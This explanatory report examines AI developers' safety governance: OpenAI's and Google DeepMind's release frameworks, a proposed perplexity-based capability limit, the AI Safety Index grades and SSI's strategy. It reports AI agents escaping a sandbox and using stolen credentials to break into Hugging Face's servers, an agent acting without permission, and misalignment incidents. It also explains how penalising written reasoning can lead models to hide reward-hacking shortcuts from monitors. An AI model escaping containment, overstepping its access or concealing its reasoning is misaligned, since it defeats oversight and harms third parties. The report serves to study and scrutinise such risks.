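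Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. At the time of the reorganisation, all the other foundation directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

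The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, the only time it has used its greatest power. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that can legally remove the chief executive may be unable to do so if employees and investors side with him.

### The Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

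The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, first judges whether protections are sufficient. It can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can overrule them.

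The committee can only step in if it hears of a disagreement in time. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. According to the April 2025 article, OpenAI had not named the advisory group's members. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of them are also responsible for releasing products.

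In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The split may matter for enforcement because California holds large developers to their published frameworks, and a company with two documents could argue that only the one written for legal compliance binds it.

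### Who can stop a release at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no board or shareholders of its own. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, not a public benefit corporation, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes. Alphabet's management can overrule anyone at Google DeepMind who opposes a release, and no outside trust or foundation has a say.

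Inside the company, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products. An AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, works with it on extreme risks from future systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever a human mind can.)

Google DeepMind's counterpart to OpenAI's document is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1. It uses Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, including stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to evade monitoring and to recognise the circumstances it is operating in.

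According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, Google DeepMind's central rule is that it may not broadly deploy a model until a designated internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. On paper this is firmer than OpenAI's arrangement, because the body approves a release instead of advising on it. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The analysis still considers the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and a tougher security standard.

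### From a test result to a decision

Suppose testers find, a few weeks before a planned launch, that a new model gives a novice substantial help with making a dangerous pathogen.

| Stage | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The result comes in | Staff report it to the Safety Advisory Group | Staff feed it into a wider internal risk assessment |
| Deciding whether the model crossed the threshold | The group assesses the evidence and advises the leadership | Internal reviewers compare the model with the Critical Capability Level |
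| Before release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | A designated internal body must approve a safety case |
| Before release is even in view | Safeguards must already be sufficient if the model is Critical | The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level |
| Last word | The chief executive, unless the board's safety committee steps in | The designated body, within a company that Alphabet's management controls |

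Companies exercise most of their discretion early, when they interpret test results. If novices do somewhat better with the model than with a search engine, it is rarely clear whether the help is "meaningful", and the people interpreting the result know the launch date. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. That is better than leaving the decision implicit, though the company still decides on everyone else's behalf how much risk is acceptable.

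The next judgement is whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI might add a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing. Whether that is enough depends on how persistent attackers are. Someone who tries 200 different phrasings has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. Careful reviewers could disagree about such a case, and then the chain of command matters more than the wording of the framework.

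Neither process requires an outsider's consent. Outside testers may supply evidence, but they have no vote.

### What it takes to pause

OpenAI's firmest promise is to hold back development of Critical models until the safeguards are adequate. However, it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The newsletter AINews lists a further condition, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the industry norm.

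Those are real constraints, and it would be odd for OpenAI to keep a safeguard that had become pointless. But a norm can fall. If one developer drops a protection and a second relaxes its own to just above the new norm, a third can cite both, and every company that adjusts can truthfully claim to be above average.

Google DeepMind's clearest stopping point is the safety case, which comes before broad release. But under its framework, the value of some measures also depends on how widely the industry adopts them, and under Anthropic's revised policy, a delay depends on the company's lead over competitors. All three developers therefore tie their own restraint in some way to what their competitors do.

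OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders can't measure how much OpenAI lost, but stopping work on its best models sets any developer back, so the pause deserves more weight than a published principle as evidence of its commitment to safety. However, the pause followed an accident, and a safety framework is supposed to make a company stop before one happens.

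### Incidents, dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI has been unusually open about some of its failures. In July 2026 it revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. In September OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents, in which its models had acted against their developers' intentions. The company also uses several outside testers before major launches.

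The count of nine incidents is hard to interpret, because a developer that monitors all its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them. If customers or regulators treat the count as a score, they will reward the developer that monitors least. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face break-in for long, since the victim was another company, but it didn't have to invite METR in.

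In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

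The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

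Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can have good motives and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who make trouble. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which happened. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals probably weaken outside testing. METR learns a lot from employees who explain the logs and suggest where else to look, and an employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a good reason to tell METR as little as possible.

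David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. In an Atlantic essay, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also told NPR that OpenAI's culture is broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. TechCrunch reported no connection between the resignation and the three dismissals.

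Robinson mainly objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. If each launch had a 1% chance of a severe failure, the chance of at least one over twelve launches would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. That risk may be tolerable if a severe failure disrupts customer support for a week, but clearly not if it causes a pandemic.

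The practice is reasonable only for faults that a company can repair afterwards. Engineers understand reactors well enough to calculate many of the ways they can fail, but AI developers often discover a model's faults only when large numbers of people use it. The Critical threshold exists for faults that cannot be repaired after release. OpenAI has also sometimes waited, and Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that it delayed a model release over safety concerns.

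### What written reasoning can hide

A developer has to notice its models' misbehaviour before it can report it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read that reasoning, often with the help of another model, to catch misbehaviour such as satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task.

Training can spoil this check. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then starts penalising it whenever the reasoning mentions one. If the model takes another 100 shortcuts but mentions only 60, a dashboard would show a third fewer shortcuts, even though the number the developer misses has risen from 10 to 40.

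A developer that made this mistake and published it would suffer some embarrassment but give its competitors a useful warning. But the developer would still choose what to publish, so readers couldn't tell how many other mistakes it had left out.

### A proposed limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI developers jointly restrain themselves. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the technical case on November 22, and Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, followed on November 30 with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence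 than build it in a way that gives up human control.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

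A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Developers also call this score pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

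Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress on one number, perplexity, underlies most advances in AI, so developers could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures although they help competitors see where the company stands. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects current ways of auditing models to get worse. He therefore wants developers to stop at an agreed point until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

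Some of the urgency comes from how fast pretraining loss is now falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Crossing Pachocki's range would take about eleven months at the old rate but only about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to invent and test a new way of monitoring models.

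As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

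A limit on loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

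A developer could also easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards), and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

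The companies' scores also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their averages per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's range. A limit on this average would therefore stop Anthropic first, giving it a commercial reason to object. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning would remain, and OpenAI's own models support it.

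In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could cheat with a model that never produced the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not agree on whether a subtler change to the training method counted as cheating. The three also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that a company that later broke the agreement, or a thief, could use all the accumulated methods at once. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and developers could improve the standard later.

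### Would a limit end competition on safety?

Suppose two developers each gain 8 if both respect a limit and 5 if both cross it. If only one crosses, it gains 10 and the other gains 3. Each does better by crossing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5. A penalty of more than 2 for crossing makes respecting the limit the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 4. The developers' good intentions matter less here than the inspectors and the penalty, which Altman and Brockman left open.

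With both in place, a limit would end the most dangerous part of the competition, the race to train a stronger model before anyone can supervise it. But developers would still compete on everything the limit didn't cover, starting with reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) therefore suggests tracking how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether monitoring improves, at least as closely as the usual performance measures.

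Under a common limit, customers would still choose between products based on reliability and security. Developers could still distinguish themselves by how much they disclose and how freely outside testers can work, although the limit might reduce the pressure to do more than it requires. A developer that would otherwise have stopped earlier could treat the limit as permission to go that far.

The agreement could also lead developers to compete on safety research. If they may go further only once they can monitor their models well enough, the first to solve that problem would gain commercially. Customers have so far given developers little reason to do such research. Much would depend on who judged whether the problem was solved. Every developer would want a milestone that its own methods already met, and if developers set the milestone among themselves, they would all have an interest in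 making it easy.

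## How outside graders rank the developers

Some nonprofits grade AI developers against a single standard, rather than leaving them to judge themselves. Few customers will read a long safety report on every model, but anyone can see that one company got a C+ and another an F, so grades could give companies a commercial reason to make safer models. This only works if good grades reflect how careful companies are, not just how much they publish.

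### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It sorted the evidence by 37 indicators across six domains. One indicator, for example, is whether outsiders test a model before release. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

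Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their fields, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It used the scale common at American universities, where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. The December scores below come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

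| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
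| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | | F |

The gap between third and fourth place is wider than the gap between first and third. Meta is the only company whose score rose. It climbed from sixth place to fourth, but its old score of 1.10 would also have placed it fourth, because the scores of the companies ahead of it fell.

### Where the companies differ

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
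|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which here means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that none of the three has an explicit strategy for controlling such systems. The companies avoided an F mainly because they have published relevant research and supported outside researchers.

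Anthropic's largest lead over Google DeepMind is in governance. All three leaders have the same letter grade for risk assessment, and at most one step separates them on existential safety, so their grades differ least on catastrophic risks. The top three's grades support one reviewer's complaint about "safety-washing", in which companies are "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

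Reviewers for the index also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms, partly for the limits it had defended against the Pentagon, although those limits evidently allow a great deal of military use.

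### Meta and xAI

Meta improved in four domains. It published a more detailed safety framework, ran more tests, and offered rewards for finding flaws connected to catastrophic risks. In its safety report on the model Muse Spark, Meta said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. After adding safeguards, it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

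Meta rose in the ranking mostly because it described and tested its models better, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Reviewers pointed to a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and to its chatbots that act as sexual companions. Part of the fall may come from a change in the measure, since the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undercuts its otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

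xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost ground in the same four domains. Its governance grade went from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D, and it failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found that xAI's framework has thresholds but no procedure connecting them to a decision about release, so a model could cross one and nothing would have to happen. In addition, they cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. That could not lower xAI's letter for current harms, which was already an F.

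### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in its first appearance, although the European Union has some of the world's most demanding AI rules. It has not published a framework, it did poorly on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. It also sells to the defence industry and disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems.

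The three Chinese companies have not published frameworks either, but they must file their algorithms with the government and carry out security assessments before release. Breaking the rules can cost them up to 5% of turnover. A Chinese company may therefore show a regulator safety work that an American company would publish, and foreign graders would see less of it. However, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a developer that only follows the rules could ignore the largest dangers. The reviewers called this approach "complete passivity".

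Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Grades in that domain depend more than the others on how models behave in tests and what has gone wrong in use. Reviewers also credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. DeepSeek has no similar strength to offset its lack of disclosure, and its score fell by more than half.

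### When two hundredths of a point change a grade

OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a C 2.0. Rounding to the nearest grade would have left OpenAI with a C+, so the institute appears to round down. xAI's 0.65 is likewise an F because a D- starts at 0.7. This rule fits all nine scores, those from December and those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

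The Future of Life Institute does not state the rule behind the downgrade in its method section, which covers only the averaging, so readers have to infer it. Its web page for the index lists grade boundaries only for whole letters, and its results chapter calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+.

It also rests on very little evidence. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave OpenAI a C+ instead of a C, the domain average would rise by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI's overall grade at C+. The panel also changed, with two of December's eight reviewers leaving and a new one joining.

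News reports tend to repeat the letter grades, which can make developers with different scores look equal. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, but their scores differ by 0.27. That gap is nine times the drop in OpenAI's score between the two editions.

### Grading the frameworks alone

A narrower study covers only developers' written commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve developers, listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), include only five of the nine companies in the index, because the other four had no framework to score.

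The criteria include whether a company has an executive in charge of risk and whether it says how much risk it will accept. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, did the research and used the same number of criteria for ratings it released in July 2025. In those ratings, 0% meant that a framework did not mention a practice and 100% meant an exemplary one, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

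Anthropic came first with 34% and the business-software developer Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. That is three times the median, using only practices that other developers already follow, which makes it harder to argue that stricter commitments are impractical. The potential gain is largest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

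Anthropic leads both rankings. Like the index, SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put OpenAI second, with 33% to Anthropic's 35%, and xAI last of the five companies that appear in both. The rankings differ in the middle, where SaferAI had Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 22% to 20%, while the index gives Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Companies revised their frameworks between the two exercises, so some difference is natural. The agreement is weaker evidence because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its reviewers did the scoring independently.

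Anthropic's framework received both a B-, which sounds respectable, and a 34%, which sounds like a failure, within a few months. SaferAI's scores are low partly because AI risk management is young and SaferAI measures it against practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop.

Vague wording is the more practical problem. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but the state would struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider pausing.

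### What the grades reward

An F from outside reviewers does not prove that a model is dangerous. If two developers ran the same tests and got the same results, but only one published them, reviewers would grade that one on its testing and probably fail the other, even though their models were equally safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Rewarding disclosure is still reasonable, since outsiders can only check what they can see.

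Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July, after it retreated from its promise to pause, even though reviewers complained that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new framework has more definitions, threat models and outside review, and the reviewers praised its detail. Explaining a policy thoroughly can apparently raise a company's grade more than making the policy less strict lowers it.

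The graders' own priorities also matter. The institute campaigns on AI policy and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Most of its reviewers are academics, but Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which favoured prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

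If reviewers weighted the ten indicators for information sharing equally, going from an F to an A on any one of them would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score, but that is more than three times what OpenAI needed to keep its C+.

The panel's concern with existential risk does not explain the ranking, however. Averaging the grades from the other five domains leaves the same four companies in the top four places and the same three at the bottom. Advocacy probably affects the harshness of the grades more than their order. Ranking the companies on current harms alone would change the order, with Meta falling behind Z.ai and Alibaba.

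eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A newer tracker tries to measure something closer to that. As Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports, it compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents and finds large differences, with open-weight models (those anyone can download) doing worst. A company cannot improve its result on such tests just by writing a better policy, though it could train its models to do well on them.

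The index's evidence also ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, and the company fired three safety researchers.

### Counting safety staff

Staff numbers seem harder to embellish than policies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at the leading developers. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

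That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so a ranking by headcount would put OpenAI first and Anthropic no better than second. But the estimate has no clear definition of safety work. Someone who studies whether models deceive their testers obviously counts, but an engineer who blocks spam accounts or a researcher who spends one day a week on safety may not.

The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a developer with 100 safety researchers among 2,000 employees hires 2,000 salespeople, its share falls from 5% to 2.5%, though its safety work is unchanged. As models take over more of the research, the number of people will matter less and the computing power they can use will matter more. Headcount also doesn't measure influence, and 20 researchers who can delay a release may do more good than 200 who can only make recommendations.

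*How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts publications instead, which has a different flaw. As one commenter pointed out, developers keep most of their work on language-model capabilities secret, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. A developer that released only its safety papers could therefore seem devoted to safety.

### Moonshot, the ungraded case

The Chinese developer Moonshot, which is not in the index or among the twelve developers with published frameworks, is a useful test of these measures. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes its newest model for coding, 3D modelling and financial research, not for safety. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it in October 2026. This lowered the model's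 score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

Moonshot had good reason to act. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had found that the safeguards on its previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The problem is worse for a model with open weights, because once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot take it back or monitor how they use it. They can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, though teaching it knowledge it never learned is harder.

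Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, which had scored 33% on the same test. The new model fails twice as often as it would have, but it still succeeds four times out of five. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, given the growing fears about AI-powered hacking that AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes. Reducing one kind of misuse is weak evidence of how the company would handle a model it could not control.

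The index would probably give Moonshot a poor grade because the company has no framework and few of the policies that reviewers look for. That grade might be fair overall, but it would barely reflect a decision that made a powerful model less dangerous, and headcount would not reflect that decision at all.

Graders who wanted to reward such decisions would have trouble checking the developer's claims. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot described the cuts in a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it published the weights, which it promised to do by November 4. With the weights, outsiders can test whether the model scores 81%, but they can't test the version that Moonshot says scored 90.5%, so they have to take the company's word for how much performance it gave up.

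## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Goodfire: three startup strategies

Like Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab were founded by people who had left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded SSI, which has no product yet. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, left the same year and founded Thinking Machines Lab, whose first product was a tool for customising AI models. Goodfire, a startup with a co-founder from Google DeepMind, sells interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The AI Safety Index does not grade any of the three companies.

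### SSI's plan: one goal and one product

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). The business model was meant to protect safety and research from short-term commercial pressure.

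A two-month delay for safety work does much less damage to a developer's finances and reputation if it has no customers and hasn't announced a launch date, so its researchers can take that time. SSI also wouldn't have to divide its best people between research and keeping a chatbot running.

GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that he meant safe "like nuclear safety" rather than "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for their work on harmful content. SSI's founding statement said the company would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. It did not say how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead, or who would stop the work if it fell behind.

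The plan also shifts commercial pressure to fundraising instead of removing it. SSI has about 50 employees and has raised about $8 billion. If each employee cost $2 million a year, that money would pay them all for 80 years. But computing power costs far more than staff, and a company without revenue has to go back to investors to buy a lot of it.

### How Sutskever's view of release changed

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way. Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market, which he called a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because the world would benefit from having the most powerful AI in use.

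Sutskever's main argument for earlier release was that people can't picture AI that doesn't exist yet, so demonstrating a powerful system persuades far more people than writing an essay about one. He expected that once AI began to feel powerful, developers would become much more "paranoid" about safety, rivals would cooperate and governments would want to act. If he is right, a company that keeps its strongest system hidden also holds back the evidence that would make everyone else more careful. He admitted that his change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

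Patel gave a different argument for gradual release. He said aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he couldn't think of any technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever replied that even the direct route would include a gradual release, so the question was what to release first.

That answer is a large concession, because it brings SSI closer to the iterative deployment that OpenAI practises and that David Robinson criticised when he resigned. But OpenAI has released a long series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and learned from every one. If SSI's first release is already close to superintelligence, the company will have its first real users when mistakes do the most harm.

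Sutskever's idea of the product makes safety testing harder. He described a system like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Suppose SSI tests such a system thoroughly in January and releases it, and by June one copy has spent five months learning to run a bank's trading desk. The bank would then be relying on abilities that the system didn't have when SSI tested it. SSI would need a way to test the system continuously while it learns, or to limit what it can learn, and it has published neither.

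### What SSI means to do about alignment

Sutskever told Patel that SSI differs from other companies mainly in its technical approach. He thinks today's models generalise poorly, doing well on the kinds of tasks they trained on but much worse on unfamiliar ones. He suspects alignment is difficult for the same reason. A model may learn human values from a million examples and still misapply those values in a situation unlike any of the examples. If SSI could make models generalise as reliably as people do, it might improve both their abilities and their behaviour.

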